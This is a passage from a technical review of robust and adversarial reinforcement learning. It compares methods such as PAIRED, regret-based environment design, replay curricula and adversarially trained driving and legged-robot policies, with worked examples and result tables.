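| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost 0.1 centimeters of accuracy in the training range, compared with 0.9 for RARL and 1.6 for EPOpt. RAPO also did better in the harder test, so this kind of protection did not require the larger losses of the other two.

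The errors in the harder test count only flights that did not crash, which favors the methods that crashed most often. The crash rates are less certain. They reportedly come from 20 flights, which cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%, and even a policy that crashes one time in ten would complete 20 flights without a crash about 12% of the time. RAPO also needs more computation per step than PPO because it runs several simulators. Neither the walker nor the quadrotor faced a new adversary trained to defeat it, so the tests measure how well the policies handled particular changes, not how they would perform in the worst case.

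## Mazes built by an adversary, and regret as the objective

The adversaries so far have disturbed environments that people designed, but an adversary can also design the environment itself. The developer specifies what may vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the adversary chooses a complete layout, called a level, for the protagonist to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design (UED). The adversary can easily make the task impossible, so the choice of its reward matters a great deal.

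### Why rewarding failure produces unsolvable mazes

Dennis and colleagues used mazes on a grid with 169 free squares. The adversary places the protagonist, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall. The protagonist sees only a patch of five squares by five and the direction it is facing, so it has to explore. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal:

$$R=1-0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of steps the agent took and $T$ is the number allowed. If $T$ is 250, reaching the goal in 20 steps earns 0.93, reaching it in 200 steps earns 0.28, and failing earns 0.

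A plain worst-case adversary, which Dennis and colleagues call a minimax adversary, receives the negative of the protagonist's return as its reward. Its maximum reward is 0, which it gets from any maze the protagonist fails to solve. The protagonist may later learn to solve a difficult maze, but it can never solve one whose goal is walled off, so walling off the goal is the adversary's safest choice.

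The protagonist learns nothing from a sealed maze, because every sequence of actions earns 0. If the uncertainty set includes even one sealed maze, the worst-case objective also ranks all policies equally. A policy that solves every solvable maze and one that never moves both have a worst-case return of 0.

### Rewarding the adversary for regret

The remedy is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It rewards the adversary for the protagonist's regret instead of its failure. Since nobody knows the best achievable return in each new maze, PAIRED trains a second solver, the antagonist, to estimate it. Each round has five steps:

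1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist attempts it several times, and the algorithm records its mean return.
3. The antagonist attempts the same maze several times, and the algorithm records its highest return.
4. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's mean from the antagonist's highest return to estimate the regret.
5. The adversary and the antagonist update to raise this estimate, and the protagonist updates to lower it.

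The table works through four invented mazes with $T=250$.

| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's mean | Minimax adversary's reward | PAIRED adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both solve it in 20 steps | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

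An impossible maze now gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist fails too. The adversary gets the most reward from a maze that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist cannot yet solve. When the protagonist learns to solve it, that reward disappears and the adversary has to build a harder one, so the mazes become more difficult as the protagonist improves.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

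Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED yields a minimax-regret policy if the protagonist, antagonist and adversary reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist cannot raise the regret by changing their policies together.

The joint condition is necessary to rule out a Nash equilibrium in which nobody has learned anything. Suppose both solvers stand still and the adversary builds only sealed mazes. Neither solver can gain by moving, since the goal is out of reach, and the adversary cannot gain by opening the maze, since neither solver would walk to the goal. The joint condition excludes this equilibrium because the adversary could open the maze while the antagonist learned to reach the goal.

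Another theorem applies to tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, every minimax-regret policy does too. Suppose one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, while another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximizing the worst-case reward selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its lowest reward is 0 rather than −1. Minimizing the largest regret selects the second, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

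The theorem requires the returns for success to differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The maze reward does not meet this requirement, because successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the protagonist solves every solvable maze, even at a perfect equilibrium.

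Training may not reach an equilibrium in any case. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that the proof treats the protagonist as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains neural networks that act partly at random. They consider convergence unlikely. In their alternative, the adversary only sets the probabilities of levels on a fixed list, gets a bonus for spreading probability across the levels, and learns much faster than the protagonist. As with the double loop for linear control, the faster adversary makes a convergence proof possible, but only to a point where neither side can improve by making small changes. The version they tested, which relaxes some of the proof's assumptions, outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

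### Transfer to mazes designed by people

To test PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues trained one protagonist with it, another against a minimax adversary with the same building tools, and a third with domain randomization, which placed the goal and blocks at random. They then ran the trained policies on layouts designed by people. The table gives the success rate on two of the hardest layouts, with five random seeds and ten attempts per seed.

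| Layout | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED also had a large advantage on a layout of 16 connected rooms. All three methods handled easier layouts, but the minimax policy did significantly worse than the others on a grid with 50 scattered blocks. The minimax policy therefore lost performance in easy conditions without gaining much in difficult ones. PAIRED's policy still failed most of its attempts at the two hardest layouts.

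A population of minimax adversaries did not help the protagonist learn to solve longer mazes. In Vinitsky and colleagues' work, the adversaries in a population pushed a robot in more varied ways, but here every adversary is rewarded for sealing off the goal.

Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated hopper whose adversary applied torques to its joints. They raised the adversary's torque limit from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength over 300 rounds. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and its hopper coped better with changes in mass and friction. Using regret as the objective thus partly replaced careful tuning of the force limit. The experiment did not include a minimax adversary with a well-chosen permanent limit, as in RARL, so it does not show whether regret works better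 than such a limit.

### A weak antagonist hides regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's reward depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the best route through a maze earns 0.8 but both solvers fail and earn 0, the true regret is 0.8 but the estimate is 0, so the adversary gets no reward for building such mazes. Dennis and colleagues worried that an antagonist that stopped improving would limit the difficulty of the mazes. They tried using the best performer in a group of agents as the antagonist, but this worked less well, perhaps because an antagonist that keeps changing cannot coordinate with the adversary.

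Unsolvable mazes can also stall PAIRED at the start, even though it gives the adversary no reward for them. In another version, the adversary filled in the grid one square at a time. Its protagonist learned to solve mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary using this method builds mostly impossible mazes, so both solvers earn 0 and the adversary gets no information about how to improve.

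*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposes fixing PAIRED by encouraging more random behavior and training the two solvers to imitate each other. It reports that these changes made PAIRED comparable to methods that replay saved levels.

### Estimating regret without an antagonist

Replay methods do not use a learned maze builder. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, saves those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the protagonist on them repeatedly. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to saved levels. These methods often estimate regret from the protagonist's predictions of its return. One common score measures how far the protagonist's return exceeds its predictions, and another compares its predictions with the highest return it has achieved on the level.

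Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores in a simulated robot-navigation task. They found that the scores tend to follow the success rate rather than the regret, so training spends much of its time on levels the robot has already mastered. They proposed scoring levels by learnability instead:

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the protagonist's success rate on the level. The score is highest, at 0.25, for a level the protagonist solves half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and to 0 if the protagonist always succeeds or always fails. In its standard form, their method tries 5,000 random levels, saves the 1,000 most learnable, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels.

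To measure robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and calculated each policy's success rate on its worst few percent of them, a form of CVaR. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success, but training on learnable levels gave higher success rates on the worst levels.

Their most informative comparison scored levels by the failure rate, $1-p$. When they allowed only solvable levels, this score was close to the true regret and worked as well as learnability. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, it became the plain worst-case score, and training did poorly because it concentrated on those levels. In this task, regret was a good objective, and the problem was the usual estimates of it.

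Learnability is also flawed, because it gives a score of 0 to a solvable level that the protagonist has never solved. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that learnability did poorly in mazes where the protagonist sometimes needs a key to open a door. Few random mazes require the key, and those that do are the hardest to learn. Their alternative score is high when a run turns out worse than the protagonist predicted at the run's most promising moment. It improved both PLR and ACCEL, though it also gives 0 to any level the protagonist has never solved.

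Mead and colleagues also tested learned maze builders. One that finished building the maze before the protagonist entered did much worse than every other method on ordinary mazes. They attribute this to a lack of variety and the difficulty of working out which walls had raised the final score. Another builder added each part of the maze only when it came into the protagonist's view, so the algorithm could reward the builder during the run. This builder did best on the key mazes, and its advantage grew with the size of the training mazes, but training took about four times as long as with replay.

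### Exact regret against estimated regret

Regret can also reveal that a policy has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was almost always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that just runs to that corner has a high average return, but its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore choose those mazes.

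With domain randomization, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough to prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could also calculate the best achievable return, and therefore regret, exactly. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three of their test environments, even when only one in 100,000 of the original training levels was informative.

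Estimated regret was less reliable. In a task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated the best achievable return as the highest return so far. The informative levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance. This made the estimated regret on these levels too low, and ACCEL did not select them often enough.

### When regret cannot fall any further

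Even exact regret can misdirect training if the protagonist lacks the information it needs. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the protagonist can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for pulling any other. In the other levels the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are ten times as large.

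When the correct lever is hidden, the protagonist can only guess. Its expected return is −9.69, compared with 10 for a policy that happens to pull the correct lever. The table shows the regret of two policies.

| Policy | Answer hidden | Answer visible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 19.69 | 1.97 | 19.69 |
| Guess only when the answer is hidden | 19.69 | 0 | 19.69 |

Both policies are minimax-regret policies, although one ignores the answer even when it is visible. An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing mazes that hide the answer, where the protagonist has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues trained a protagonist with PLR and exact regret, and it performed poorly even when it could see the answer.

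The two policies have the same worst-case regret, so they are equally good under minimax regret, even though the second does better elsewhere. The usual explanations for over-caution are that the objective requires it or that training failed to optimize the objective, and neither accounts for the lost performance here.

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to keep the policy's behavior unchanged in the highest-regret levels, then minimize the worst regret in the remaining levels that the protagonist can tell apart from them. Repeating this extends the improvement to more levels. A protagonist trained with their algorithm, ReMiDi, guessed as well as one trained with PLR when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

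Another experiment mixed ordinary walking tasks with levels in which a simulated robot had to guess an arbitrary action. On undisturbed walking, the Ant robot scored −50 after training with exact regret, −49 after training with the plain worst case, and 257 after training with ReMiDi. Switching from regret back to the plain worst case would therefore not have solved the problem.

They designed these tests to expose the weakness, and they note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. The weakness cannot arise when one policy can do as well as possible on every level. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a given history of observations could have come from an earlier level, which may be impractical outside simple environments.

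### Fourteen ways to choose terrain

Most of this evidence comes from small mazes, but *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five random seeds each. A level was a patch of ground with adjustable slopes, stairs, gaps, blocks and bumps. The robot succeeded if it walked a set distance without falling. Each cell gives the success rate on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, then on structured terrain that none of the methods had trained on.

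| Training | Go1 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 34.9% / 30.2% | 20.9% / 22.3% | 14.9% / 9.9% |
| Domain randomization, easy terrain only | 61.6% / 38.6% | 59.5% / 28.3% | 14.1% / 8.0% |
| Difficulty adjusted to success | 62.3% / 45.8% | 60.1% / 42.8% | 16.5% / 11.9% |
| PLR | 45.9% / 38.3% | 33.5% / 37.0% | 14.3% / 10.2% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% / 40.5% | 31.1% / 45.2% | 17.0% / 15.4% |
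| ACCEL | 53.7% / 45.1% | 54.7% / 38.3% | 17.4% / 17.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% / 37.3% | 23.0% / 27.1% | 17.6% / 14.9% |

PAIRED did poorly on every robot except Spot, where all the methods performed similarly on random terrain. It took nearly twice as long as methods without an antagonist. Training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which was meant to fix PAIRED, did not help much here. It changed the protagonist's success on random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points on any robot.

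The method most often among the best was a simple rule that makes the terrain harder when at least half the robots succeed and easier when they travel too short a distance. Even plain domain randomization did well on random terrain if it trained robots only on easy terrain. ACCEL also starts with easy levels, so its success may owe as much to that as to its estimate of regret. On unfamiliar terrain, however, adjusting the difficulty worked much better than training only on easy terrain.

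Domain randomization over the full range trained policies on the same full-difficulty terrain as one of the tests, yet on every robot some other method did significantly better in that test. Its low scores therefore reflect a failure to learn from levels that were too hard at first, which shows how much the order of training matters. On four of the five robots, the methods that did best on the hardest quarter of random levels were also among the best on average, so there was little sign of a trade-off between performance on hard levels and average performance. The experiment used only estimated regret, so it does not show how well exact regret would have worked.

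### When to keep the absolute worst case

Regret and worst-case return give the same objective when the best achievable return is the same in every environment. If that return is $b$, a policy's regret is $b$ minus its return, so its regret is largest where its return is lowest. For example, $b=1$ in every solvable maze scored only by success. A designer who can remove the impossible cases can then optimize the worst case directly, without an antagonist.

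The two objectives differ when some environments limit even the best policy. Regret counts a drop in return from 100 to 90 the same as a drop from −90 to −100 if both could have been avoided. When the second drop means an injury or a destroyed machine, the absolute return matters more. In the floor-crossing example, the minimax-regret robot walks carefully and accepts a return of −10 on ice, but standing still may be the right choice if −10 represents an injured bystander.

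Maximizing worst-case return also suits a designer who has a good model and wants protection against small errors in it. This aim is common in work on robust Markov decision processes, and Beukman and colleagues contrast it with UED, where the designer knows very little about the environments the agent will face. A narrow uncertainty set around a reliable model is less likely to contain an impossible task, which would make every policy look equally bad in the worst case.

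When the designer cannot tell in advance which conditions are impossible, an algorithm can try to learn which ones are. For tasks in which the agent must avoid failure, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which conditions a policy could survive. The classifier serves a similar purpose to PAIRED's antagonist, and its errors have similar consequences. If it rejects a difficult but survivable condition, the agent may never learn to handle it.

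## Cars and legged robots trained against disturbances

When a car or legged robot is controlled by a fragile policy, it crashes or falls. With an over-conservative policy, it moves slowly, wastes energy or strays from its path. In a maze or simulated hopper task, failure does no damage and excess caution only lowers the score. The driving experiments below were all run in simulators, but several of the legged robots also walked on real ground.

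### An adversary with a reason to be gentle

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on a straight three-lane road without other traffic. A run lasts up to 10 seconds, and leaving the road counts as a failure. Every 0.05 seconds the protagonist sets the acceleration and steering, and the adversary disturbs them by up to 0.6 meters per second squared and 4 degrees, which is 20% of each maximum.

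If the adversary's reward is the exact opposite of the driver's, as in RARL, the adversary almost always does best by pushing at full strength. Ma and colleagues saw some drivers trained this way become too cautious, and others fail so early in training that they never recovered. Some adapted to the constant full-strength disturbance and coped badly with anything else.

The team therefore gave the adversary a bonus for restraint:

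$$r_{\text{adversary}}=-r_{\text{driver}}+r_c$$

At each step, the bonus $r_c$ adds 3 to the adversary's reward for each of the two disturbances that stays below its limit, for a maximum of 6. A weak driver does badly under any disturbance, so early in training the adversary loses little by collecting the bonus with gentle disturbances. Once the driver has improved, only a strong disturbance may do enough harm to make up for the lost bonus. With the bonus, the game is no longer zero-sum, because a gentle disturbance can leave both players better off.

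The adversary earns the full bonus for any disturbance within the limit and no bonus for a larger one, so a disturbance at 99% of the limit earns as much as no disturbance. The bonus still restrains the adversary, because the adversary draws each disturbance from a bell curve. If the curve is centered on the limit, half the disturbances exceed it and earn no bonus.

The bonus may also have removed most of the adversary's reason to cause a crash. A perfect driver earns at most 3.5 points per step, which leaves a gentle adversary with a net gain of 2.5 points per step. A crash costs the driver 5 points and ends the run, so the adversary gains 5 points once but loses the bonus for the remaining steps. Unless the run is nearly over, the adversary does better by keeping the car on the road and slightly off its line. Ma and colleagues wanted an adversary that causes failures with the least force,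 but these rewards favor one that seldom causes failures.

### Training against the opponent's past

They also replaced RARL's alternating training with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player has two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent's average behavior, and the other learns to imitate the player's own past behavior, using a stored sample of its actions from throughout training.

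The driver therefore trains against the adversary's earlier attacks as well as its current one. Vinitsky and colleagues use a population of adversaries for the same purpose, but here the variety comes from one adversary's history.

To test the drivers, Ma and colleagues froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. The ordinary driver started with a high path reward and no failures, but got worse quickly as the adversary improved. Drivers from alternating training earned about as much reward as the ordinary driver, although the bonus reduced their failures. The driver trained with both fictitious self-play and the bonus never left the road, and its path reward stayed near 400. Each test had 500 runs, so with no failures, the true failure rate against that adversary is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%.

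The team also changed the car. In one test they limited how fast the steering could turn, to imitate a real test vehicle, and in another they moved the axles. The driver trained with both changes again failed less often than the ordinary driver, but its path reward was slightly lower. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers had both lower rewards and more failures than the ordinary one.

Ma and colleagues suspect that training settled on poor equilibria. Differences in the amount of training data may have contributed. From the same starting point, the ordinary driver made 10,000 further updates with a batch size of 4,000, while each adversarially trained driver made 20,000 with a batch size of 400. Training times were similar, but the adversarially trained drivers learned from a fifth as much new data.

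Path reward is a poor measure of caution. A car within 5 centimeters of its lane's center earns 3 points per step for position, and a car 10 centimeters away earns 0.97. Slowing from the highest speed to the lowest lowers the reward by only 1 point. A lower path reward may therefore reflect slight wobbling rather than slow driving. The observations about steering came from the real test vehicle, but Ma and colleagues left testing these policies on it to future work.

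### Disagreement as a sign of danger

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) kept opposing rewards but gave the two players opposite attitudes to risk. Their protagonist drives around a simulated speedway using camera images. After every ten actions by the protagonist, the adversary takes full control of the car for one action. The adversary joins training only after 550,000 steps, because when it joined earlier, the protagonist never earned any reward.

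The driver's network has ten branches, each trained on a different sample of the data and each giving its own estimate $Q^k$ of an action's return. The driver scores an action by the average estimate minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_k\big[Q^k(s,a)\big]$$

The adversary adds the variance term to its own estimates instead of subtracting it, so it seeks out actions whose results are uncertain. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for both agents. Suppose there were four branches instead of ten, and all four estimated the value of braking at 4, while three estimated overtaking at 8 and one at −4. Overtaking has the higher average, 5, but its variance of 27 lowers its score to 2.3. Braking has no variance and keeps its score of 4, so the driver brakes.

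Disagreement among the branches measures the network's uncertainty about an action, which is different from how much the outcomes vary. If all ten branches have learned that overtaking causes a crash one time in a hundred, their estimates match and the penalty disappears. Pan and colleagues also drop the penalty after training and choose actions by the average estimate alone. The risk term therefore mainly changes which situations the driver practices, so it is closer to a change in training than to a more cautious final objective.

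A crash or a stuck car carries a 2.5-point penalty. The table shows the best average penalty per run, where zero is perfect. All five drivers have ten-branch networks.

| Disturbance in training | Risk term | Undisturbed | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random | No | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Adversary | No | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random | Yes | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
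| Adversary | Yes | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A score of −0.1 corresponds to one penalty in 25 runs. Without the risk term, training with the adversary improved the driver's results under both kinds of disturbance, but on an undisturbed track it led to three times the crash penalty of random training. Adding the risk term removed that disadvantage. Crash penalties don't measure whether a driver is slow, although a driver that didn't move would be penalized for getting stuck.

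### An adversary that backs off near a fall

RACER, the 2026 successor described in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, reverses the adversary's attitude to risk. It measures danger directly from the robot's state. For a simulated walker, the risk $R(s)$ grows when the torso drops below a set height, tilts too far or moves too fast. The adversary's reward is

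$$r_{\text{adversary}}=-(r_{\text{protagonist}}+R(s))$$

so it loses reward whenever the walker is already close to falling. As in the driving game of Ma and colleagues, the two players now share an interest. The reasoning is that a push on a falling robot only produces more experience of lying on the floor. On the walking task, weakening attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while strengthening them there severely destabilized training.

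Disagreement between value estimates can also make the protagonist too pessimistic. SAC, the underlying algorithm, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating an action's value. If an action is worth 80 and the critics estimate 100 and 60, training uses 60. Attacks widen such gaps, so the protagonist undervalues actions for a reason unrelated to the worst-case objective. To counter this, RACER penalizes the squared difference between the critics' estimates, scaled by the estimates' typical size.

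After training, a new adversary attacked each frozen protagonist. RACER had the highest mean return on all four tasks, including 300 for the walker against 258 for RARL and 254 for QARL, the curriculum method on which it builds. The standard deviations were close to 50 for the walker and as large as the mean on the hopping task, so five seeds are too few to establish the ranking firmly. On the hopper, the best strength for the critic penalty raised the return under altered physics from 93 to 132, but a strength ten times smaller lowered it to 67. All of these tests were simulated, and none included Pan and colleagues' method.

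### A price on each push

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes an idea from linear control, an adversary penalized for the strength of its disturbances, and applies it to four-legged robots. The adversary applies a single force, in any direction, to the robot's center of mass. Its reward at each step is the robot's shortfall minus $\eta$ times the strength of the push. The shortfall is the difference between the highest reward the robot could get for following commands and staying upright and the reward it actually gets. A discount factor of 0.8 limits the adversary's horizon to about five steps, so it favors pushes that do immediate harm.

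Training also constrains the robot's policy by requiring the long-run average of the same difference to stay below zero, so the robot's cost may average at most $\eta$ per unit of push strength. Whenever the policy breaks this limit, the algorithm gives the limit more weight relative to ordinary reward. As with CoDRA's cost-to-energy ratio, the bound covers only pushes from the adversary used in training.

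In a preliminary simulation, random forces of up to 100 newtons made training collapse. Raising the limit gradually avoided the collapse, but the final policy was still worse than one trained with the adaptive adversary. When the team removed the constraint, the adversary overwhelmed the robot, which became so cautious that it hardly moved forward in one of the simulated tests. A better-balanced training process corrected this extreme caution.

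Long and colleagues also trained an A1 quadruped to walk on its hind legs. Its adversary could apply up to 50 newtons of force but never exceeded 30. In simulation, the team then hit the robot with forces of 100 to 150 newtons, each lasting 0.2 seconds. It fell less often than a robot trained with random forces in every condition except a vertical force of 140 newtons. Against newly trained adversaries, their larger Aliengo robot also followed a commanded speed of 1 meter per second better than the alternatives on slopes, stairs and uneven ground.

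Long and colleagues ran the physical tests as demonstrations, without counting falls or measuring speed or energy. They filmed people kicking the Aliengo and dragging it by the leg on stairs, and put it on a greased floor beside a robot running the built-in controller. They also hit the standing A1 with 3- and 5-kilogram balls.

Such demonstrations cannot show that the adversary was necessary. *Booster Gym* (2025) trained a humanoid with random variation and no learned adversary, then released a 10-kilogram weight at the physical robot from a meter away. The robot lurched but regained its balance within a few steps.

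### Counting failures on real terrain

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) counted failures on humanoid hardware. The adversary can corrupt the robot's sensor readings and motor commands and change the strength of its joints. At every step, the adversary first chooses whether to attack, and it receives a fixed penalty for each attack. It is rewarded for making the robot fall, tilt or lurch, so its reward is not simply the opposite of the robot's.

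The adversary's penalty is meant to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. An adversary that attacks at every step wastes most of its attacks on moments when the robot is stable. The robot can also learn to recognize the constant interference and move defensively all the time, without correcting the weakness that makes it fall. In simulation, the penalized adversary did not attack the robot on flat ground but attacked briefly as it began to climb stairs.

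In simulation, as the team raised the attack limit through four levels, the undisturbed performance of policies trained under constant attack fell below that of policies trained with domain randomization. Policies trained under selective attack lost performance more slowly. When the penalty for attacking was too high, the adversary attacked so rarely that the robot learned little from it.

At the chosen settings, training with selective attacks did not make the simulated robot less accurate in undisturbed conditions than domain randomization did. Its error in following a commanded speed was 0.195 meters per second, against 0.206 with domain randomization. The comparison does not include the undisturbed error of a policy trained without any disturbance, against which a loss of accuracy would be most likely to appear.

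On the physical Unitree G1, the team ran each policy 20 times on every terrain. The slopes were 30 degrees, and the steps were 16 centimeters high.

| Terrain | Failures with domain randomization | Failures with selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Stairs | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Gravel | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sand | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Grass | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

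The adversarially trained policy had fewer failures on all five terrains, with a total of 10 against 36, though the gaps on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance. In a separate test, the physical robot had to copy a 48-second dance. The policy trained with domain randomization built up tracking errors and became unstable after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished.

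### A robust robot that walked faster

Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, measured speed on a physical robot, TopA, a 20-kilogram biped whose knees and ankles move together through linkages. In training, an adversary falsified the commanded speed and the sensed direction of gravity, and pushed on the feet. The walking policy first trained without the adversary for 1,000 iterations, with random pushes and varied masses. The adversary and the policy then took turns learning for 200 iterations each, repeating this five times.

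The simulated results include motor torque, a rough indicator of effort. Each cell gives the value without the adversary, then with it. The error measure combines errors in linear and turning speed.

| Motion | Tracking error | Mean torque |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 0.47 / 0.52 | 28.5 / 31.7 |
| Right | 0.33 / 0.23 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Left | 0.34 / 0.28 | 25.9 / 29.0 |
| Turning counterclockwise | 0.35 / 0.30 | 23.4 / 25.5 |
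| Turning clockwise | 0.35 / 0.26 | 23.4 / 24.6 |

Adversarial training raised the torque by 5% to 12% and reduced the tracking error in every motion except walking backward. The robot trained without the adversary fell when walking forward. TopA's robustness therefore seems to have required more torque rather than less accurate tracking. When the team added strong random changes to the commanded speed, TopA's success rate was 73%, compared with 12% without adversarial training.

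The physical robot then walked an indoor course of about 100 meters, over tiles and wood and through narrow corridors. It took about 6 minutes without adversarial training (an average of 0.28 meters per second) and 3.1 minutes with it (0.54 meters per second). The robot did not develop the slow, defensive gait that a worst-case objective might produce. Maslennikov and colleagues do not say how many times the robot walked the course, and the additional rounds of training may account for some of the improvement.

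Better modeling helped more than the adversary. A policy trained on a simplified model without the linkages could not finish the course. Under steady simulated pushes, it kept the robot upright for an average of 4.8 seconds out of 10. Modeling the linkages raised this to 8.5 seconds, and adding the adversary raised it to 9.7. With an accurate simulator, a policy has fewer errors to withstand, so it can be less cautious.

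### The unmeasured price on hardware

None of these studies measured how much performance a physical robot loses when its policy is trained for robustness. That would require running a robust policy and a well-trained ordinary one on the same robot in calm conditions, and comparing their speed, energy use and accuracy over many runs. The walking course and the dance come closest, and in both the robust policy did better. But the comparison policies had also trained with random variation, which may have already made them conservative. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this kind of training, called domain randomization, as giving up optimal performance for robustness.

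Modeling errors act like disturbances, so even an ordinary policy on a physical robot faces disturbances from its first step, including on a flat floor. A robust policy can be faster on the physical robot because it spends less time recovering, even if it would be slightly slower in the simulator. Its disadvantage is more likely to be extra effort, like the torque in TopA's simulations, than lower speed, but Maslennikov and colleagues did not report energy use on the course.

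More recent hardware work has not closed the gap. *ADP* (2026) measured a humanoid's recovery time and speed error after strong pushes in simulation, but only showed the physical robot recovering. Its "adversarial" part makes the robot's motion more realistic and does not disturb the robot. *ADAPT* (2026) tries to keep the policy from being cautious all the time by giving it an estimate of the current disturbance, so that it can respond to a push when one occurs.

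Repeating the same push on a heavy robot is laborious and risky, which may be why so many physical tests are demonstrations. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) automated much of this work for a small set of humanoid tasks. A robotic arm holds the humanoid, disturbs it, detects failures and resets it for the next attempt. The team used the arm for training, but researchers could also use it to alternate calm and disturbed runs and measure how much performance each policy loses in each condition.

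## Perturbed observations and the source of the lost performance

Nobody can compute the best possible policy for a physical robot, so it is hard to tell whether a loss of performance was necessary. The question is easier to study when the adversary falsifies only the protagonist's observations and does not change the environment.

An adversary that perturbs observations shows the protagonist a false state $\nu(s)$ when the true state is $s$. It can usually choose any false state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The protagonist chooses its action from the false state, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state and the action. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the protagonist sees the true state and the adversary changes what happens next.

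Ice lowers the return that even the best policy can get, but a false reading does harm only if it changes the protagonist's action. If the best action is the same for the true reading and for every false one the adversary can show, the optimal policy loses nothing under attack. Any performance lost to robust training in such a task is due to a failure of training, not the worst-case objective.

### When the optimal policy is also robust

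Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the protagonist chooses from a finite list of actions and that no permitted false reading, in any state, changes which action is best. The ordinary optimal policy then acts the same with or without the attack, so its return under attack equals the best undisturbed return. No policy can do better under attack, because the adversary can always show the true state, so the optimal policy is also the most robust one.

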